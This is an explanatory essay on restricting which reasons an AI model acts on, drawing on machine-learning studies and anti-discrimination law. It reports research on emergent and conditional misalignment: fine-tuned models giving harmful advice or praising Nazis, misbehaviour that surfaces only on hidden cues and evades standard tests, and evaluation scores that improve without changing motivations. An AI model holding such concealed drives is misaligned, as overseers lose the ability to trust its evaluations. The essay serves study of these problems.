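# Specifying which reasons an AI model may act on

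## What is the difference between restricting outputs and restricting reasons?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model turns inputs into outputs using a calculation that its developers fitted to data rather than wrote by hand. Rules for such a model can restrict its outputs or its reasons. An output specification limits what the model may produce. It might ban instructions for making explosives, or cap the share of loans that end in default. A reason specification limits which factors may lead the model to its output. A ban on refusing loans because of where people live is a reason specification, because the lender may still refuse the same people over unpaid debts.

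In a hypothetical lender's past records, everyone with a sound repayment history happened to live in the north of the city and everyone with a poor one in the south. The lender has two models for screening applicants, one whose output depends only on repayment history and one whose output depends only on postcode.

| Repayment history | Postcode | In the past records? | History model | Postcode model |
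|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | North | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| Poor | South | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sound | South | No | Approve | Refuse |
| Poor | North | No | Refuse | Approve |

The two models make the same decision on every past application. Their error rates, approval rates and default rates are therefore equal, and both models pass or both fail any output specification checked against the records. Suppose the lender adopts a reason specification that makes repayment history a permitted ground, meaning a factor that may influence the decision, and postcode a forbidden ground. The history model complies, but the postcode model violates the specification even on the applications it decided correctly.

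The distinction between restricting outputs and restricting reasons is not always sharp. The rule "Give the same decision to any two applicants with the same history, whatever their postcodes" mentions only outputs, yet it would rule out a model that relies on postcodes. But it also covers people who never applied, so anyone checking it has to invent the two applicants missing from the data. A simple reason specification is often just an output rule that also covers hypothetical cases.

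### How training leaves the route open

Developers start with a large formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a procedure that adjusts them. In training on examples, the procedure repeatedly compares the model's output with a recorded right answer and changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error. In training on rewards, known as reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a grader scores it, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the basic form of both methods, the grade depends only on the output.

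Suppose a model gives each applicant the score *w·r* + (1 − *w*)·*z* and approves anyone who scores above one half. Here *r* is 1 for a sound repayment history and 0 for a poor one, and *z* is 1 for a northern postcode and 0 for a southern one. The model uses only repayment history when *w* is 1, only postcode when *w* is 0, and a mixture of the two in between. In the records, *r* equals *z* for every applicant, so the score equals *r* whatever the value of *w*. All these models therefore have the same error on the records, so the error cannot be used to choose between them.

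How much the model relies on each input then depends on something other than the examples, possibly something nobody considered. Suppose the developers give history and postcode separate weights and start both at zero. Because the two inputs are equal in every example, each correction changes both weights by the same amount, and training ends with each weight at one half. A southern applicant with a sound history then scores exactly one half, which is the cut-off, though nobody at the lender chose that result.

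The same thing happens in real systems. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored it and kept running to the end. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was. The varied levels served the same purpose that the two missing rows would serve for the lender.

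Language models also pick up accidental cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces several unintended behaviours in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its training data, to patterns in that data. The causes were often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation in one dataset. Experiments that removed data supported the causal link.

Rewarding a behaviour can reinforce any of several motivations that lead to it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what reinforcement learning selects for, starts from the principle that training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that pursuit of reward for its own sake, pursuit of long-term power and a patchwork of narrow habits could all produce the same top-scoring behaviour in training, then lead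 to different behaviour once the AI is in use. This argument relies on a simplified model, and the original essay adds that which motivation emerges also depends on what the AI learned before reinforcement learning began and how simple each motivation is to encode.

### Operative, stated and justifying reasons

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, including children, because his business requires it. His operative reason, the one that actually moved him, is his own advantage. The justifying reason is what makes the decision right, whether or not he acted on it. In this case, it is that overcharging inexperienced customers would be wrong. Suppose he also tells people that he believes in honest dealing. That is his stated reason, the one he gives when he explains himself, and it did not move him even though it is a good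 reason for a fixed price.

The philosopher Velleman compares a similar shopkeeper, who gives correct change to attract customers, with one who would rather shortchange people and refrains only because it is forbidden. Both give correct change.

Kant was mainly interested in the moral worth of such actions, which a lender need not attribute to software. But he also had the more practical complaint that conformity resting on the wrong ground is "only contingent and precarious", because the same ground will at other times lead to the opposite act. The postcode model is accurate only while the people who repay live in the north, just as the merchant is honest only while honesty is profitable.

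For example, the postcode model might refuse a southern applicant who has missed several payments, and cite the missed payments in its explanation. The missed payments are the stated reason, and also the justifying reason, because they make refusal right. The operative reason is the postcode. The model has therefore violated the reason specification, even though its decision is correct and its explanation cites a true and relevant fact. Experiments are needed to find out how often actual models explain their decisions with a justifying reason that was not the operative one.

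The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acts, and from reasons that merely explain what the person did. In one of its examples, a person who vacuums early in the morning may believe she has two reasons to do so, that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act on only one of them. Someone can therefore have a good reason without acting on it. Likewise, a loan model may receive the repayment history as an input and give it no weight.

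Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that operative reasons are the wrong thing to ask about, because nobody can discover the motivating reasons of a large, opaque model, and people subject to its decisions need a justification in terms of normative reasons. However, when they discuss a queue for donated kidneys, they allow that a society may hold that a patient's race should never enter the calculation. That commitment is itself a restriction on operative reasons, and a good justification for the finished queue does not establish that the model followed it.

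### Reasons without settled beliefs

In philosophy, a motivating reason requires someone who takes something into consideration, and whether AI models do that is an open dispute. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) presents the sceptical argument that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, which is evidence against its having stable inner states that function as beliefs. On the other side, some researchers think that AI systems develop internal representations of their surroundings. We can also describe models without settling this dispute. Under Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour, without assuming anything about its real nature. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language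 Models*, proposes understanding these models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

An operative reason is a factor that causally influences the output, so that changing the factor changes the output or its probability. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* measures the influence of a pattern of computation in much the same way, by how far it is counterfactually responsible for what the model does. On this definition, a postcode can be an operative reason in a spreadsheet formula, whether or not the spreadsheet is conscious.

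The definition is broad enough to count a misspelt street name as an operative reason when it changes a decision, although no one would call it a reason if it had distracted a human clerk. This breadth suits a lender, who also wants to rule out the influence of misspellings.

Testing for causal influence can also seem too coarse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who runs into a burning house to help a trapped child, but does so for the praise and reward. The fact that the child is trapped causally influences both this rescuer and one who cares about the child. To tell them apart, one has to vary something else, such as the prospect of reward, without which the first rescuer would stay outside.

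The counterfactual test involves changing one factor, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. For example, a lender can submit the same application twice, once with a northern postcode and once with a southern one. If the decision changes, postcode was an operative reason.

Ward and colleagues use a version of the test for aims. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have served the agent just as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When asked whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 replied that the person should call the emergency number and not attempt self-treatment. When the question added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a caution about allergy. By their definition, GPT-4 gave the first answer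 partly to get an ambulance to the person. The test doesn't involve inspecting the model's beliefs. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with a definition based on beliefs and goals if the agent responds optimally to every such change in circumstances and switches actions only when the new one is strictly better. Real models meet these conditions only approximately.

In another of their trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused the same request when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably caused the refusal by also making the dangerous subject more conspicuous, though a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn. Holding everything else fixed is much harder when adding a sentence to a prompt than when changing a column in a loan file.

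### Specifying, complying, checking

Anyone who wants to restrict a model's reasons has to say which reasons it may act on, get it to comply, and check that it did.

The lender can forbid postcode as a reason, but the applicant's old school or bank branch may reveal nearly as much. Anti-discrimination law has long used lists of forbidden grounds, and how to treat proxies, the factors that stand in for those grounds, is still contested. A general-purpose language model raises a different problem because its input is free text, with no columns to permit or forbid. Developers of such models write their rules in prose. A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a document that describes how a developer's model should behave and why.

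An attempt to comply can fail even when the rule is clear. Deleting the postcode column leaves the school and the branch, which may still indicate the postcode. The lender could instead add examples that break the link between history and postcode, as the varied CoinRun levels did for the coin, or it could intervene inside the model. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, converts its input into long lists of numbers before producing an output. An activation direction is a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to a concept, perhaps the applicant's neighbourhood. Researchers can measure or remove it.

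The lender can check its model's reasons with the counterfactual test or by measuring activation directions. With a language model, people can also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. But a chain of thought gives the model's stated reasons, which are evidence about its operative reasons only to the extent that the two agree. Ordinary behavioural tests can also mislead. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training may raise a model's scores on safety evaluations without changing its underlying motivations, so a model with unwanted drives could still pass.

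Succeeding at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. The lender might write the right rule and train a model that follows it exactly, but still be unable to prove this to an auditor who can see only past decisions.

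## Why not judge a model by its outputs alone?

A refused applicant experiences only the refusal, and a lender loses money only on loans that go bad. Both depend on the model's outputs, which anyone can record and count, while its operative reasons are hard to discover. It would be simpler to test the outputs thoroughly and ignore the reasons. The main argument against doing so runs as follows:

1. Any finite set of tests is compatible with many different operative reasons.
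2. Models that act on different reasons can give different outputs in new conditions.
3. Models in use meet conditions that the tests did not include.
4. Therefore, passing the tests does not ensure that a model will behave well in use.

### Many reasons fit the same tests

The claim about finite tests has one clear exception, when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. The hypothetical lender has four kinds of applicant, so four tests would show how its model behaves in every case. But a model with 46 yes-or-no inputs has about 70 trillion possible cases, and a language model accepts any text.

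In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. The two forecasts match for the first weeks, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first forecast and about 5% in the second.

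Real training might still reliably find the sensible model among the many that fit. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, five times from scratch, then adapted each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models were about equally accurate, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings.

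The researchers then measured whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor walking, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, so some relied on gender far more than others did. Accuracy was a poor guide to which ones did, so a lender who chose among these models by test score would be choosing their reliance on gender almost at random.

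### New conditions can separate the models

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs but only 0.3 points on brightened versions, so some changes to the images make the copies' accuracy vary much more than others do.

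Some differences in reasons never affect an output. If everyone with a sound repayment history always stayed in the north, the postcode model would never make a mistake. The premise is therefore only that outputs *can* differ. This is enough for the argument because the developer usually doesn't know which changes are coming.

Testing a model in one new setting is of limited help. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that when many models fit the training data, one of them may do well in new conditions by accident.

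### Using the model can change the conditions

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

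Another system in the project was less accurate, but it learned rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* gives another probable cause, that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

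Asthma was therefore a useful predictor of survival in the records. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit. A hospital that followed it might have sent people with asthma home, taking away the treatment that had made the prediction accurate. In this case, using the model would have created the new conditions.

Choosing a model by its test score can favour one that acts on the wrong reason. D'Amour and colleagues point out that when a misleading pattern predicts the answer in the test data, the highest-scoring model has to use it. This is worse than ordinary underspecification, where good and bad models score equally well.

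A better test of the outputs would have needed data on asthma patients who had not received intensive care, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care to collect such data. Here, doing so would have meant withholding treatment from people who might die without it.

The researchers rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as removing asthma as an input, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

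Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a type of model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can delete or redraw a suspicious curve in this type of model.

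The project never used the neural networks on patients, so the case is evidence of a hazard, not of actual deaths. Simpler models had learned the asthma pattern, and the project's members inferred from this that the networks had learned it too.

### The same code in a different context

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reviews and extends that work.

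In the original experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In these examples, a user asked for programming help, and the assistant supplied code with security holes and gave no warning. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. It gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or praise for Nazis, about 20% of the time. When they made the prompts look more like coding tasks, the figure rose to 65%.

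The researchers also fine-tuned models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misbehaviour.

In the classroom comparison, both insecure datasets trained the model on identical answers, so someone who inspected only those answers would have found no difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that the classroom request gives an innocent reason for the insecure code, whereas the original examples fit an assistant that harms its users. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the experiment measured the models' answers and not the reasons they acted on. Other researchers have since trained models on identical data and obtained different values by varying what the models had learned beforehand.

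The 2026 follow-up weakens the contrast. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the classroom dataset in seven runs. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers added a note that the user was preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The effect was small in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. An innocent purpose in the training examples therefore prevented most of the misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 some remained and appeared only when the prompt resembled the training data.

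Other experiments in the same paper show that standard tests can easily miss a problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. That model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, and 25% of the time when told to format its answers as Python code.

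*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar problem with a method meant to prevent this kind of spread. The researchers told a model to be malicious while training it on insecure code, so that the instruction would account for the insecure code. The model then behaved well by default, but an instruction that mentioned writing code, even secure code, brought back some of the misbehaviour.

All these experiments used output tests, but the researchers knew which prompts to try because they knew what was in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues think that a developer without this knowledge would be unlikely to guess the right cues, and that trying every possibility may be impractical. Even someone who cares only about outputs, and sees these experiments only as support for more testing, therefore benefits from knowing what might be influencing the model, because it helps them decide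 where to test.

### Can a reason wrong someone if the outcome is the same?

Another argument for restricting a model's reasons is that people can object to the reason for a decision even when the decision is correct. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of her race, but she has missed so many payments that a model considering only her payments would also have refused her. She has not lost a loan that she should have received, but she can still complain that she was entitled to a decision based on her own record and didn't get one. This complaint would stand even if conditions never changed and the model's decisions were always correct.

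Some philosophers doubt that a person's reasons for acting affect whether the act is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who has been ordered to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital and asks whether he may do it. She thinks it would be absurd to reply that it depends on whether he would be aiming to destroy the factory or to kill the children. In her view, the answer should depend on what the bombs would do and whether the circumstances justify it, while the pilot's intention is relevant to judging his character.

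T. M. Scanlon takes a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Someone deciding what to do considers the facts for and against each option, which do not usually include their own motives. On this view, if the missed payments justify refusing the loan, the refusal is generally permissible, whatever led to it.

This is a serious objection to the applicant's complaint, but it does not weaken the argument about new conditions. Scanlon accepts that people's intentions can matter as evidence of what they will do next. A developer who asks whether a model relies on postcode is asking about a property that affects how a product will behave, much as a car maker might ask about the brakes, rather than examining their own motives.

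Scanlon also allows exceptions, including some cases of discrimination, in which the reason for an act changes its meaning for the people it affects. How this applies to software is less clear, since software presumably feels no contempt for anyone. But if a lender knows that its model penalises people for their race and keeps using it, an applicant can object to the lender's choice without attributing any attitude to the model.

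### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that AI decisions need good justifications rather than accurate accounts of what caused them. They point out that people often trust things they don't understand. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, and an appeals court examines the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without trying to discover what really moved the judge. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model even if nobody can explain how it works, as long as it is reliable and the way it distributes benefits and harms has an acceptable ethical justification.

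Some of their own examples suggest that judging outputs alone is not enough. In a footnote, they accept that an appeals court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe, however good the written opinion was. They also imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs that treats patients less favourably if they drive a red sports car. They argue that understanding such a system would not make people trust it. But people would lose trust because they had learned that the system used an irrelevant factor.

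The argument for judging a model by its outputs also depends heavily on the condition that the model is reliable. Trials of paracetamol are informative because future patients' bodies are much like those of past patients. The asthma model was also reliable on past patients, but it would have become unreliable when hospitals changed their treatment in response to it. A justification for the model's past decisions would not have revealed this.

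Judging a model by its outputs alone works best when a competent person assesses each case independently. Suppose a model recommends a treatment, and a doctor checks it against the patient's condition and wishes before accepting it. The doctor's reasons then determine what happens, and the model's reasons matter much less. This safeguard is lost if the doctor approves every recommendation without checking.

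### OpenAI's move towards judging outputs

Developers have found practical advantages in judging outputs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a change in how OpenAI trained its models to handle dangerous requests. The company had previously trained them to comply or refuse according to what the *user* seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 model supplied the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance when a user asked in technical language, but refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

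The new method, safe-completions, focuses on whether the answer itself would be dangerous. During reinforcement learning, one grader gives the answer a safety score *s* and another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is *h* × *s*. A very helpful answer that seriously violates the safety policy has an *s* of 0, so its reward is 0. A refusal that explains itself and offers safe alternatives can still get a good reward. Both graders receive only the request and the final answer.

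To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and kept safety about the same for clearly harmless or malicious requests, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activities. On 2,000 random prompts from the same pool, human reviewers rated 90% of the new method's answers as safe, against 87% for the older method. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older method's in 30%.

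The researchers also compared GPT-5, which used the new method, with o3 on 620 prompts related to biological weapons. Among unsafe answers, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison isolates the method's effect less well because the models differed in many other ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of safety research that treats the problem as one of producing safe and informative outputs.

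The success of safe-completions is good evidence for judging outputs when the danger lies in the text itself. Working bomb instructions are equally dangerous whatever led the user to request them or the model to write them. But that method concerns the user's reasons, so its success does not show that a model's own reasons are unimportant. OpenAI also kept some role for the user's intent. If users say they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to other people.

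### Which decisions need a restriction on reasons?

Judging outputs is enough when someone can check each output before it does any harm and its value doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. A translation that a bilingual editor has read is one example. Even a correct number from an invalid derivation is harmless if someone has checked the number and nobody needs the derivation. Monitoring outputs can also be enough for a spam filter, because its mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to correct.

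Knowing a model's reasons matters more when its mistakes are serious and appear too late to undo. Hospital admission is the clearest example, because the model's decisions can change the pattern they rely on. It also matters more when an AI system acts without supervision in situations its developers could not test. The reasons a model acts on are evidence about its future behaviour, and they supplement output tests rather than replace them.

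The applicant's complaint matters when people are entitled to a decision made on certain grounds, as they are with jobs or donated organs. Both concerns apply to lending. A lender needs its predictions to stay accurate when people move house, and it may also owe applicants a decision that does not depend on race, even if it would have rejected them anyway.

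## How does anti-discrimination law separate permitted from forbidden grounds?

In US courts, a job applicant can challenge an employer's reason for turning them down. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes race, colour, religion, sex and national origin forbidden grounds in employment. Lawyers call such traits protected attributes, and treating someone worse because of one is called disparate treatment. Most US employers may reject an applicant for almost any other reason, even a poor one. A court therefore has to determine the employer's actual reason, which the employer may want to hide.

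### How a court infers a hidden reason

The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, in 1964. He believed that the company discriminated, and he joined a protest that blocked the roads to its St Louis plant with parked cars. In 1965 the company advertised for mechanics but rejected Green when he applied. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out a three-step procedure for cases in which nobody has admitted acting for a forbidden reason.

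To make an initial case, Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that it rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. These facts prove little by themselves, but they rule out the two most common innocent explanations for a rejection, a lack of qualifications and a lack of vacancies.

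The company then had to give a legitimate reason. It cited the blockade and a later protest in which someone had chained a door shut with employees inside. At this step an employer has to produce evidence of a reason but does not have to persuade the court that it acted on that reason, so the stated reason may or may not be the operative one.

Finally, Green could try to prove that the stated reason was a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one. The Supreme Court considered one question especially relevant, which was whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done comparably serious things. This comparison approximates a counterfactual test. Nobody could resubmit Green's application with his race changed, so the court looked for a white worker with a similar record. When the case returned to the lower courts, they found no pretext, and Green lost.

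Showing that an employer's stated reason is false does not always reveal the real one. A halfway house in Missouri fired Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, supposedly for breaking rules. The trial judge disbelieved the employer but thought the real reason might have been personal dislike. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a judge who rejects the employer's explanation may infer discrimination but does not have to. An auditor who finds that a loan model gave a false explanation has the same problem, because the factor that actually affected the decision could be race or a misspelt street name.

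### When two reasons contribute

Suppose an employer scores applicants and hires anyone with at least 60 points. A woman's qualifications earn her 70. The interviewer deducts 8 points for a weak reference and 8 more because she is a woman, so she ends up with 54 and is rejected. Without the deduction for her sex, she would have scored 62 and been hired.

Her sex was therefore a but-for cause of the refusal, meaning the decision would have been different without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that Title VII protects gay and transgender employees, the Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which is the counterfactual test. A decision can have several but-for causes. The weak reference was another, since removing that deduction would also have given her 62 points.

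Now suppose the reference costs her 20 points instead of 8. Her score is 42, and without the deduction for her sex it would be 50, so the employer would have rejected her anyway. Her sex counted against her but was not a but-for cause. (If each deduction were 20 points, neither would be a but-for cause, a known weakness of changing one thing at a time.)

Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer breaks the law if a protected attribute was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even when other factors also motivated it. If the employer proves that it would have rejected an applicant anyway, the court can still declare the violation, order the employer to stop discriminating and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order the employer to hire her. The applicant therefore has a valid complaint that a forbidden ground influenced the decision, even though she would have been rejected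 on legitimate grounds alone.

This lower standard does not apply to every discrimination claim. An 1866 statute bans racial discrimination in making contracts, including loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that a plaintiff suing under it must prove but-for cause.

### Liability without a forbidden reason

Duke Power, a North Carolina company, used to confine its Black workers to the lowest-paid department at one of its power stations. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it added two aptitude tests to the high-school diploma it already required for jobs in better departments. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. White employees who had joined before the diploma requirement were doing their jobs well without a diploma.

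In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power because its job requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers and nobody had shown that they predicted performance in the jobs. The company was liable even though the lower courts had found that it did not adopt the requirements in order to discriminate. This kind of liability is called disparate impact. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), Congress later wrote it into Title VII through the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

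A disparate-impact case also has three stages. The plaintiff first identifies a practice and shows that it disproportionately burdens a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is lawful only if the work demands it. Even if the employer's defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, such as a lighter test that would select capable workers just as well.

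None of these stages requires the court to determine which reasons the employer actually acted on. The plaintiff proves a pattern in the outputs, and the employer responds with a reason that justifies the practice, which need not be the reason it adopted the practice.

Lawyers disagree about why the law should work this way. Some think an unjustified disparity is wrong in itself because it shuts people out for no good purpose, while others see disparate impact as a way to catch intentional discrimination that can't be proved directly. The Justice Department took the second view in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the doctrine covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also reduces business necessity to a requirement that the practice rationally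 serve a valid business purpose, and treats aptitude tests, which were at issue in *Griggs*, as presumptively job-related.

The opinion does not change Title VII, and *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that private plaintiffs may still sue. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already stopped investigating disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, denounced the enforcement plan behind this change, citing the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions.

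### Criterion or motive?

In 1985, Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went swimming at a council-run pool in Eastleigh, England. The pool was free for anyone who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so she got in free and he paid 75p. The council wanted to help pensioners and had no wish to favour women.

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided by three votes to two that a council had directly discriminated against Mr James by offering free swimming only to people who had reached state pension age. Direct discrimination is the British counterpart of disparate treatment. The council's rule did not mention sex, but the statute that fixed pension age set it at 60 for women and 65 for men, so the rule also treated them differently. Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman, and the council's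 kind motive was no defence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result that year in *Dekker*. A Dutch training centre had refused to hire a pregnant applicant because its insurer would not cover her maternity leave. The centre's motive was financial, but the court held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination because only women can be pregnant. This was so whether or not the employer was at fault.

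US law depends less on intent than the usual emphasis on it suggests. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect future children. The Supreme Court treated this as disparate treatment despite the protective motive, because the policy openly sorted people by sex. Motive matters when a criterion is neutral on its face and overlaps only partly with a protected attribute. A US plaintiff must then prove that someone chose the criterion for a forbidden reason, or rely on disparate impact where a statute allows it. British courts also examine the decision-maker's mental processes when the criterion itself does not reveal discrimination. If the criterion merely has an uneven effect, British law treats it as indirect discrimination, which a defendant can justify as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

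A legal test based on the criterion used suits a model better than one based on motive. If a formula gives free entry to women at 60 and men at 65, its effect on Mr James is clear from the formula. But most postcodes contain people of several races, so a model that uses postcodes would usually fall under indirect discrimination.

### Two ways to write the list

Title VII lists the forbidden grounds and permits the rest. US credit law does the same. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, religion, marital status and the receipt of public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a lender to consider any information it obtains, as long as it does not use the information to discriminate on a forbidden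 ground.

Anti-discrimination law can permit a fact as a ground for one decision and forbid it for another, or permit its use in one direction only. A lender may ask about marital status to learn what rights it would have if the borrower defaulted, but may not use the answer to discriminate when judging creditworthiness. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, but may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Removing such facts from the data would be a crude way to comply, because it would also prevent the permitted uses.

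The other design lists the permitted grounds and excludes the rest. In Britain, once an employee qualifies for protection against unfair dismissal, the employer must prove its reason for dismissing them and show that it belongs to one of five categories. Four of these are capability, conduct, redundancy and a legal bar on continuing the work. The fifth, "some other substantial reason", exists because legislators cannot foresee every good reason. The tribunal also considers whether the employer acted reasonably in treating the reason as sufficient. Many US contracts that allow dismissal only "for cause" work similarly.

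Judges apply a related idea to public officials, whose powers come from statutes with particular purposes. Somerset County Council banned deer hunting on its land, largely because a majority of councillors found hunting morally repugnant. The statute allowed the council to manage the land for the benefit of its area. In *Fewings* (1995), the Court of Appeal found the ban unlawful because the councillors had not considered that purpose. Simon Brown, one of the judges, distinguished between considerations an official must take into account, those the official must ignore, and those the official may consider or ignore. A loan policy could use the same scheme, making repayment history mandatory, race forbidden and length of employment optional.

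The choice between the designs matters most for factors that nobody thought about. If a model learns to penalise misspelt street names, a list of forbidden grounds probably allows this, but a list of permitted grounds does not. The second list is safer but makes the model less accurate, because it also rules out useful evidence that its drafters did not foresee. The choice can also change what each side has to prove. A British employer defending a dismissal must prove the reason it acted on, whereas Green had to prove the company's reason.

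### Lenders must state their reasons

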